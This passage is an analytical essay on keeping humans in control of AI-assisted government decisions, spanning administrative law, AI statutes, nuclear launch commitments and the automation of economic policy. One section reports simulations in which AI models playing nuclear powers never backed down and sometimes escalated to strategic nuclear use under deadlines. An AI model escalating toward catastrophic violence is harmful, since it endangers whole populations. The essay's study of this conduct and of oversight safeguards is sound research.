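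Under the Carltona principle, British law often does not require the minister to decide personally, but there are exceptions for some serious powers. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a law on detention without trial required the secretary of state to consider each order personally, and so overturned Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from custody. The court looked at the wording of the law and the seriousness of the power.

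It is doubtful whether Carltona extends to software. A minister cannot discipline an AI system as they could a civil servant, although they could still answer to Parliament for what it did. Parliament has sometimes avoided the question by legislating. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions, provided an official is responsible for operating it. The need for this provision suggests that ministers cannot assume they may leave other decisions to computers without similar legislation.

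A minister who formally keeps the power to decide must actually make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract gravel from good farmland unless the agriculture minister had no objection. A court quashed his refusal of one application because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A housing minister who automatically followed an AI system's objections would be vulnerable to the same argument. Like the SCHUFA judgment, *Lavender* concerns who really decided, but its principle is not limited to personal data and could apply to a general regulation. A challenger would still need evidence that the minister had stopped exercising judgement, which is easier to find in a written policy than in a habit of agreeing.

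Section 301 of Title 3 of the US Code expressly lets a president delegate his statutory functions to the head of a department or agency, or to another of its officials whose appointment requires Senate confirmation. The delegation must be in writing, he can revoke it at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does. An AI system does not qualify, since the Senate cannot confirm it. The section does not list every way a president can delegate, but it would be a poor basis for giving an AI system the power to set tariffs.

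A president must make some decisions personally. In 2005 the Justice Department advised that a president could have a subordinate put his signature on a bill with a signing machine, as long as the president himself had decided to approve it. On that advice, a president could not let a machine decide which bills to sign.

A related American rule limits what work the government can give to contractors. A 1998 law defines an "inherently governmental" function as one so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it, such as making value judgements on the government's behalf. Gathering information and giving officials advice normally fall outside the definition. Under 2011 guidance, however, a contractor's work can go too far if it is so extensive, or so close to a finished product, that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. An AI system that sent a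 minister a complete budget the night before the deadline might do the same. This test is more useful for AI advice than one based only on who signed the decision, although the rule was not written for software that an agency runs itself.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office told a taxpayer named Pintarich in a letter that it would accept a payout of about 839,000 dollars, including interest, by the end of January. An official had generated the letter by entering information into a template system and had not checked it before it went out. Pintarich paid, but the office later claimed that he still owed interest. He argued that the letter recorded a decision to release him from the remaining interest.

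In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court ruled against the taxpayer. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so there had been no decision to waive it, even though the office's letter indicated otherwise.

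The ruling let a government department disown what its software had told a citizen, even though it sounds like strong support for human decision-makers. It could also weaken judicial review if an agency argued that an automated output was not a decision and left a court nothing to overturn. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the law had to adapt because agencies were increasingly making complex decisions without human mental processes. People in cases like this one would have been better protected if the court had judged what the office did by how its letter appeared to the recipient.

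*Pintarich* does not prevent parliament from authorising automated decisions. Australian social security and migration laws already treat some computer outputs as decisions by an official. The ruling also does not require much thought from a minister who has a brief. If she read an AI system's recommendation for two minutes and agreed with it, she would have gone through a mental process. The ruling's test is whether someone made a decision, which is a much lower standard than whether they considered it properly.

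### Immunity at central banks

Central bank officials have a more personal reason to check AI advice, because many central bank laws protect them from lawsuits over acts they perform in good faith. This protection is meant to keep the fear of being sued from affecting their decisions. Khan (2018) argues in *Legal Protection*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that it supports independence but requires greater accountability in return.

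*AI and Central Banks*, by the IMF lawyers Liu, Gullo and Bechara, argues that a central bank remains responsible for a decision even when it relied heavily on AI and the system's output was flawed. The paper compares AI to outsourcing, where a bank can delegate work but stays responsible for its core functions. It recommends humans in the loop and "kill switches", and suggests that audit committees examine the bank's use of AI. A central bank should also be able to explain how far an AI output influenced a decision. That would be hard to do for interest rate decisions, because committee members may not know how much a forecast changed their minds.

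In Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks*, Gullo, Bechara and their colleague Federica Giordano warn that immunities and good-faith protections may come under strain if officials rely on AI without meaningful oversight. Presumably this is because these protections exist for officials who exercise judgement, and someone who forwards an AI output has exercised none.

An official could reply that good faith usually means honesty, and that trusting a well-tested system is honest even if the system turns out to be wrong. The argument that officials could lose protection is a warning about how courts might rule, and it doesn't cite a case in which one did. It probably matters more for supervising banks than for setting interest rates. The owners of a wrongly closed bank have an obvious loss to sue over, whereas a borrower who paid more because of a bad rate decision would struggle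 to bring a claim.

### How far the law reaches general policy

Human oversight rules written specifically for automated systems mostly protect individuals and don't cover AI advice on general policy, but there are some exceptions. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps keep electricity, water and road traffic safe, and AI meant to influence elections, both of which can affect a whole population. Several governments have also promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

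Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions. The person with the power to decide must keep that power and remains solely responsible for any measure on which AI was used. The law is not limited to decisions about individuals, so it could plausibly cover a ministry's general administrative measures. It is less likely to cover a bill or a political choice by the cabinet. It does not specify how much the responsible person must understand or check.

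Two laws that took effect in 2026 are weaker counterexamples. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January, requires human supervision of high-impact AI. The Act's definition of high-impact AI includes government decisions that affect the public, such as those about eligibility for services and the collection of fees. This wording might also cover a general rule, but the examples suggest that it refers to decisions in individual cases.

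Vietnam's AI Law took effect in March. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, says the law bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that oversee and control AI. The article suggests that letting people's judgement weaken through over-reliance on AI might also break the law. That reading seems too broad, since disabling a control normally means taking some action against it. The ban could still matter for policy if a ministry had given its economists the power to stop a forecasting system and someone then took that power away.

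| Rule | Trigger | Human role | Reaches general policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | System intended for a high-risk use | Understand, monitor, override and stop it | Rarely |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects on a person | Intervene, normally when the person asks | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks | No |
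| Canadian directive | Administrative decision about a client | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Hardly ever |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Provide oversight suited to the use | Sometimes |
| Italian Law 132 | Public administration uses AI to support its decisions | Keep the power to decide and sole responsibility | Probably, for administrative measures |

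General policy is more regulated than the table suggests, because ordinary public law applies to it. A minister who issues a regulation must have the legal power to do so, and courts can often examine whether the reasons were lawful. Someone challenging an AI-assisted regulation could rely on *Lavender* even without a statute on AI. But in Britain, Acts of Parliament are largely immune from this kind of challenge, and cabinet advice is usually confidential.

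Legislators have good reasons to treat the two kinds of decision differently. A person who loses a benefit needs a remedy soon and can point to a specific error, while voters and parliament are supposed to judge a tax policy. A regulator that could inspect every brief to a minister might also gain too much influence over elected government. These arguments support leaving the choice of policy to the political process. They are much weaker as reasons to let ministers conceal that an AI system recommended the policy, because parliament can question ministers' reliance on AI only if it knows about it.

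## Nuclear launch: the commitment to keep heads of state in control

Governments have promised more clearly to leave nuclear launch to people than any other decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none by Israel or North Korea. The statements are political commitments that no court can enforce, and some cover much more of the decision than others. For example, a government can promise that its president will give the final order and still rely on software to determine whether an attack is under way.

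### What the governments promised

In January 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That October the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the warnings and briefings the president receives before deciding.

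On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step because China had now publicly agreed. But the statement covers only the decision. Congress also used narrower wording in that year's defence act, which protects human action in executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the broader promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them.

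China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems stay under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording addresses weapons that fire without orders, but does little about a leader who gives a properly authorised order because of a bad forecast.

Russia told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. A decisive role might not require human approval of every launch. India made a plainer promise when Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told a UN debate in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

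These promises may require leaders to give up very little. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that authoritarian rulers don't want to hand such decisions to anyone else. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the power to order a launch. A US president can also order one without anyone's agreement. The promises therefore keep a person in control, but they don't make that person more accountable or divide the power among several people.

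Still, some states have reasons to want automation. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne (2026) cites in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because a machine that fires automatically would not back down as a leader might. A state might also fear that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter for that situation, and the ChinaTalk podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command even though the United States does not.

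### Why the nuclear powers rejected resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly tried to turn these separate promises into a common demand. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine countries that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

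Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, which would mean these three abstained or did not vote. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with the published list.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which include the sensors, computers and radio links as well as the launch order itself. The Assembly also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not start a launch decision autonomously, and to voluntarily tell relevant forums how they carry this out.

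Pravda.Ru attributes the lack of support to vague language that could restrict military development. The resolution leaves "control" and "oversight" undefined, and Russia had already objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them. This explanation is less convincing for Britain, France and the United States, because their own 2022 commitment also covers everything critical to informing a decision.

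On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, and Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. They therefore seem to have objected to something specific to the nuclear text. One likely objection is to its opening statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee safety from them, which is awkward for governments that rely on those weapons for deterrence. They may also have disliked other countries telling them to publish their nuclear doctrines.

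The United States opposed both resolutions. Its delegation warned that the general resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", and Klare considers its vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that view. The United States had supported a similar general resolution in 2024, so the change of administration probably affected its vote more than the wording did.

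In November 2026 an agreement among the three largest powers briefly looked possible. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a deal on control over AI in the nuclear sphere. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), the three countries had dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine from the possible agenda for a summit in Shenzhen.

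The summit on 19 November produced no such deal. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the leaders' declaration, whose four points do not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue could take up AI, but Reuters noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that it has no timetable. Donald Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

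At a conference in December 2026, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for full human control of these weapons, ETV Bharat (2026) reported. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### From the first warning to the order

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could take half as long or less. Satellites detect the heat of the launch. Officers then compare satellite and radar data, decide whether the attack is real, and bring the president into an emergency conference. Advisers describe the attack and the prepared responses, and the president chooses a response. By most public estimates, he has ten minutes or less to choose. He then proves his identity with a code, and crews carry out the order.

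That deadline depends partly on policy. It applies if the president wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could wait for the first explosion or for proof that the alarm was false. India has long campaigned at the UN for states to take weapons off high alert, which would give leaders more time whether or not AI was involved.

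AI could enter this process before anyone fires a weapon. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a launch and disable the weapons beforehand. If an AI system predicted that a rival was preparing to fire, a commander might attack the launchers with conventional bombs or a cyberattack. A promise about nuclear orders would not cover that attack, but the rival could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

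AI could help distinguish missiles from harmless signals at the warning stage. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov had no launch authority, so a commitment that only the Soviet leader could order a launch would not have protected his role.

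Better software would not remove the need for someone like him. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack, the chance of a surprise attack in a given year is p, and the system raises f false alarms a year on average. When both are small, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

p / (p + f)

If the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in 1,000 and there is one false alarm every ten years, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent. Most alarms would still be false, but officers who had never seen a false alarm would be more inclined to believe an alarm. An alarm during a crisis deserves more weight, because an attack is more likely then.

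The next stages depend on combining and summarising information. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that an enemy could corrupt the data an AI system relies on. Radar is a useful check on satellites only if the two can fail separately. If one AI model interpreted both, it could make the same mistake twice, which would look like confirmation.

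As with a cabinet brief, an AI system could also influence the choice by leaving options out. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also from the Arms Control Association, predicts that algorithms will give commanders under pressure a list of responses that omits creative ones. A president with eight minutes left may not think to ask about waiting if it isn't on the list.

| Stage | Possible use of AI | Covered by a promise about the decision alone? | Covered by "informing and executing"? |
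|---|---|---|---|
| Before a launch | Predict that a rival is about to fire | No | Arguably |
| Warning | Separate missiles from harmless signals | No | Yes |
| Assessment | Combine satellite and radar data | No | Yes |
| Briefing | Summarise the attack and draft options | No | Yes |
| Order | Choose a response | Yes | Yes |
| Execution | Send orders and control weapons | Unclear | Yes |

Even the broader wording guarantees only that a person takes part at each stage. An officer who glances at an AI assessment and forwards it might meet that requirement, and automation bias makes this a realistic worry.

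It is hard to tell how much of this is already happening. Scharre and Depp, writing in 2026, think nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although AI is starting to be used in the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The New Republic's account, based on contracts and commanders' statements, is more alarming. Both could be right, since an intelligence system that nobody classifies as nuclear could still influence what a president believes about a rival's intentions.

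There is also a case for giving the president AI advice. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares such advice with the present arrangement, in which he would have a few minutes to judge options he could barely examine. An AI tool might estimate the military effects and civilian death toll of several options, including ones nobody had prepared. The argument is reasonable because the present arrangement is so poor. But with so little time, the tool's mistakes would be hard to catch.

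### What AI models did in simulated crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

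In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked actions from 30 descriptions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that player knew it was accidental.

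No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Pravda.Ru repeats a claim that models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of the simulations. That would be 20 of the 21 games, but readers can infer little from such a broad category about how often the models fired nuclear weapons.

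Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This is the most worrying result for real advice, because a launch decision always has a deadline and the people who write the question decide how to describe that deadline.

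However, each model played only 12 games against the others. Judging by the totals, only four of GPT-5.2's games were open-ended, so its zero per cent win rate in those games is based on four defeats. The accidents could only make a crisis worse, and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

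More importantly, the models were playing leaders. The same models might be more cautious as advisers asked to list a president's options. The games also had no human who could reject a bad suggestion. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and others, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That comparison is more relevant to governments, but it still doesn't measure how AI advice changes a person's decision.

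### Turning the promise into procedures

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, argues that human authority over nuclear launch will be meaningful only if security agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

The least demanding proposals concern the information a leader receives. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends that decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment and be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence. It also proposes testing hotlines regularly and extending crisis communications to incidents involving AI. Governments could agree on many of these steps without a comprehensive treaty. Labeling an assessment as AI-produced would help only if the leader could ask someone about it, so each briefing would also need an officer who had seen the underlying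 data.

Pravda.Ru describes proposals to physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centres through one-way links and human operators, and a launch would still require two mechanical keys. This could stop an AI system from firing a weapon, but false information could still reach the president through the one-way link.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that hidden errors can cause escalation even with humans in the loop, and proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. A limit would force engineers to consider the whole system, but it would be very hard to prove that a country meets it. If an event has not occurred in n years, a rough 95 per cent upper bound on its annual probability is 3/n. About 80 years without an accidental launch therefore rule out only annual risks above roughly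 4 per cent, and that bound is far too high to be reassuring. Proof that a country meets a stricter limit would have to rely on engineers' estimates of how each component might fail.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to all of these proposals. Russia could not prove that its warning system contains no AI without revealing how the system works, which might help an enemy deceive it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot inspect software. Verification is difficult even with access, because an operator could install a different version of the software the day after inspectors left.

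An agreement that nobody can verify may still be worth having. Unlike secretly keeping extra missiles, which gives a country an advantage over its rival, secretly relying on a faulty warning system endangers both countries. Each government therefore has a reason to adopt safeguards on its own. That reason weakens if leaders come to believe that AI would give them a decisive speed advantage, so hotlines and longer decision times would remain useful even between countries that did not trust each other's promises.

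### What carries over to economic policy

Advice can largely determine a finance minister's decision before she makes it, as it can a president's. A rule on the information she receives would therefore protect her judgement better than a rule requiring her signature.

A finance minister has far more time to decide than a head of state considering a nuclear launch. Germany's VAT cut took weeks to pass, which was long enough to commission another forecast. A finance ministry can also let auditors and parliament inspect an AI model without helping an enemy defeat it, although it may have to keep some market-sensitive forecasts secret for a while.

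A nuclear launch is irreversible, so a person should have to approve every one. That reason is much weaker for a quarter-point change in an interest rate, because a government can correct an economic measure after it takes effect. A central bank that raises rates too far, for example, can lower them at its next meeting. Rate changes also recur, so officials can learn when to trust a system's advice, which nobody can do with launch orders.

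## Which economic policy decisions can be automated

Governments automated parts of economic policy long before AI, mostly by writing formulas into tax and benefit law. Central banks also consult formulas when setting interest rates, although people still vote on the rate. Economists have argued for half a century about when a formula should replace an official's judgement, and most of their arguments also apply to AI systems.

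### Formulas that came before AI

An automatic stabiliser is a tax or benefit that supports spending in a slump without anyone making a new decision. Suppose a worker earns 3,000 euros a month and pays 600 in income tax. If she loses her job and receives 1,500 euros in untaxed unemployment benefit, her earnings fall by 3,000 euros, but her disposable income falls by only 900, from 2,400 to 1,500. The state absorbs the other 2,100 through lost tax and the benefit. Legislators set the tax and benefit rates years earlier, so they are over the loop, and nobody has to approve the extra spending when a slump begins.

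Automatic stabilisers are probably the most successful automation in economic policy. They need no forecast, because each payment depends on something that has already happened to a household, such as a job loss. Total support grows as more people lose work, and each person's payments end when they find a job. Germany's 2020 VAT cut, by contrast, required ministers to judge how bad the slump would be and how long it would last.

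A trigger automatically starts a new programme when a statistic crosses a threshold. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed sending money to US households whenever unemployment rose quickly. Payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. Unemployment had crossed that threshold early in every US recession since 1970.

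The unemployment rate crossed the threshold again in July 2024, when its three-month average reached 4.13 per cent, up 0.53 points from a low of 3.60. But the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm had warned that the signal might be false, partly because immigration had brought more people into the labour market. Congress had never adopted her proposal, which set the first year's payments at 0.7 per cent of national output. If it had, the trigger would have released about 200 billion dollars that the economy did not need.

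Waiting for certainty also has a drawback, because it delays help. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. A government that wants help to arrive in time must accept some false alarms. Whether 200 billion dollars is too much to spend on a false alarm is a political question.

The best-known formula for interest rates comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor, who published it in 1993:

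i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, in per cent, that the central bank should set. The neutral rate, r*, is the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Inflation over the past year is π, and π* is the central bank's target for it. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain.

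Suppose the neutral rate is 2 per cent, inflation is 4 per cent, the target is 2 per cent and output is 1 per cent below its sustainable level. The rule gives

2 + 4 + 0.5(4 − 2) + 0.5(−1) = 6.5 per cent

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so an extra percentage point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. Borrowing then becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, which slows spending.

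Taylor did not want central banks to follow his rule mechanically. He pointed out that the Federal Reserve departed from it in 1987 by cutting interest rates after a stock market crash, and he thought such judgement would remain necessary. Central banks mostly use the rule as a check on their own thinking.

### Why tie officials' hands

A fixed rule can work better than discretion, which means choosing each policy setting case by case, even though an official with discretion could always do what the rule would have done. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible choice. People can predict this, so they build. Economists call this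 problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce stops being the best plan to carry out.

The same thing can happen with inflation. Suppose a central bank wants 2 per cent inflation and 4 per cent unemployment, but the lowest unemployment the economy can sustain is 5 per cent. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one percentage point. The bank tries to minimize the sum of the squared misses from its two targets.

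| What happens | Inflation | Unemployment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps its promise | 2% | 5% | 0² + 1² = 1 |
| The bank surprises people once | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| People have learned to expect it | 3% | 5% | 1² + 1² = 2 |

Once workers have signed contracts that assume 2 per cent inflation, the bank improves its score by allowing 2.5. But people notice and expect more next time, so the bank needs still higher inflation to surprise them. The process stops at 3 per cent, where another surprise would no longer improve the bank's score. Unemployment is back at 5 per cent and inflation is higher than if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

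Nobody in this example makes a forecasting error, so greater intelligence does not solve the problem. An AI system with the same goals and a free choice every month would also end up at 3 per cent. In many countries, the law or the government fixes an inflation target and an independent committee chooses the interest rate. This compromise limits the goals officials can pursue without requiring a formula for the rate.

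### Why formulas fail

A formula may need numbers that nobody can observe. Statisticians can measure inflation, but they have to estimate the neutral rate and the output gap. If the neutral rate in the earlier example were 1 per cent instead of 2, and output were 3 per cent below its sustainable level instead of 1, the Taylor rule would give an interest rate of 4.5 per cent instead of 6.5. Athanasios Orphanides's *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) compared the figures American officials had at the time with later revisions and found that the interest rates the rule recommended changed considerably. AI may improve the estimates, but nobody observes the true neutral rate, so the system would have no correct values to learn from.

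New kinds of shock can also require measures that a rule does not include. If inflation is 1 per cent and output is 6 per cent below its sustainable level, the Taylor rule with a neutral rate of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of −0.5 per cent. Central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, because savers would withdraw cash. After the 2008 crisis, several of them instead bought huge amounts of government bonds, which the rule does not cover.

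A formula can also fail because people respond to it. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a pattern in past data may disappear once a government tries to exploit it. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives the standard example, the apparent trade-off between unemployment and inflation. When governments tried to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, firms and workers changed how they set prices and wages, so inflation rose but unemployment did not fall. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies especially to AI systems that learn from past patterns.

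Danielsson and Uthemann think AI can partly overcome it. If the training data include many policy changes, a system can learn how people reacted to them and predict reactions to similar changes. It cannot predict reactions to a policy that nobody has tried. A system can learn from thousands of past interest rate changes, but when Germany temporarily cut VAT, there was only one close precedent.

People may also game a rule they know. Suppose a statute cuts VAT from 19 to 16 per cent when unemployment reaches 6 per cent. As unemployment approaches that level, anyone planning to buy a car has a reason to wait, and the delay makes the slump worse. Banks also game regulations, and Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect them to use AI to find forms of borrowing that the rules on debt treat more lightly than others. Keeping the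 formula secret would make gaming harder, but it would also prevent people from relying on the rule when they plan, which is the main advantage of having one.

### What AI adds

AI systems can use far more data than the Taylor rule's few variables. Financial authorities already hold records of bank supervision, securities holdings, loans between institutions and their own past decisions, and they could train a system on all of them. AI can also learn a policy rule instead of following one that a person wrote. Taylor set both weights in his rule to 0.5 for simplicity, whereas a reinforcement learning system tries many policies in a simulation and keeps those that score well.

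Researchers at the software company Salesforce tried automating tax policy in a simulation. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world in which AI workers earn money by gathering and trading wood and stone and building houses. The workers learn how to do best under the income tax rates set by another AI system, the planner, which learns which rates lead to the best mix of equality and output. In an early version, the planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than a schedule based on a leading formula from tax theory.

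The workers adapt while the planner learns, which makes the design a serious response to the Lucas critique. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which lowered their average rate, and the planner still did better than the alternatives. But the simulated workers could not emigrate, hire an accountant or vote. A government that adopted the resulting tax schedule would be relying on real people to respond as the simulated workers did.

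The researchers also chose what counted as a good result. They multiplied a measure of equality by total output. A tax schedule with an equality of 0.7 and an output of 900 scores 630, higher than the 600 for one with an equality of 0.5 and an output of 1,200. A government that cared more about output could reasonably prefer the second schedule.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o model plays an analyst, an economist and three committee members. The members are based on groups of similar people who have served on the real committee. The analyst uses futures prices to estimate how likely investors think a rate change is, and the economist drafts three options. The members then study economic data and reports from regional businesses, debate the options and vote.

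The best version matched the committee's real decision at 15 of its 16 scheduled meetings in 2023 and 2024. The system always got the direction right, and the average error that Hou and colleagues report implies that its one miss was by a quarter of a percentage point.

Sixteen meetings are too few to show much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 15 correct answers out of 16 runs from about 70 per cent to almost 100. The committee was also fairly easy to predict in those years. It left rates unchanged nine times, and predicting the same direction as at the previous meeting would have been right 12 times out of 16. Beating one of the statistical models used for comparison proves little, because that model got the direction right only 31 per cent of the time, less often than always answering "no change" would have.

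The system may also have learned some of the answers in training. GPT-4o's original training data ran to about October 2023, by which time six of the 16 meetings had taken place. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the simulated debate explains the result, because their agents did better than models that relied on what they had learned in training. Memorized answers could still explain part of the result, because the agents could use them alongside the debate. The agents also had the market's predictions, which are usually good two days before a meeting. A fairer test would use only meetings after the model's training ended and compare the system with futures prices alone.

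Even a perfect score would show only that the system can predict the committee's votes. In 2021 the committee kept rates near zero as consumer price inflation passed 5 per cent, and a perfect simulation would have done the same. The committee's chair, Jerome Powell, later said that with hindsight it would probably have been better to raise rates sooner. Such a system could still help a central bank guess how investors expect it to act, or show a new member what colleagues are likely to argue. Judging whether the system could set rates well is as hard as judging Germany's VAT cut, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

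### Which decisions pass the test

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for using AI in financial policy. They ask whether there are enough data to learn from, whether the rules stay fixed, whether the objectives are clear, whether one official could decide alone, whether someone can clearly be held responsible, and how bad a mistake would be. The table shows how they rate some typical tasks on four of these criteria.

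| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and compliance checks | Ample | Hardly | Clear | Small |
| Routine forecasting | Ample | Hardly | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank | Rare | Completely | Complex | Severe |
| Global financial crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

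The same criteria work reasonably well for economic policy outside finance. Raising pensions in line with inflation easily meets them, since the inflation figure is public, the goal is agreed and a mistake affects one year's payments. A quarter-point change in interest rates in normal times could plausibly be partly automated because it recurs and is reversible, although officials still disagree about how to weigh jobs against prices. A one-off tax cut in a pandemic meets almost none of the criteria.

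Decisions in financial crises are poor candidates for automation because crises are rare and differ from one another. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Pooling 38 countries over 40 years would give about 35 crises, but many of those were the same event in 2008. Authorities also tend to learn which data mattered only after the crisis. Before 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for the complex mortgage products that brought down the banks, and the law prevented regulators from combining some of the data that existed.

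Objectives change in a crisis too. A bank maximises profit on 999 days out of a thousand and tries only to survive on the remaining one, so a system trained on ordinary days would misjudge how the bank behaves in a crisis. Governments also break rules they had meant to keep, for example by rescuing banks they had promised to let fail. No system can learn those decisions in advance, because the politicians themselves do not know what they will do.

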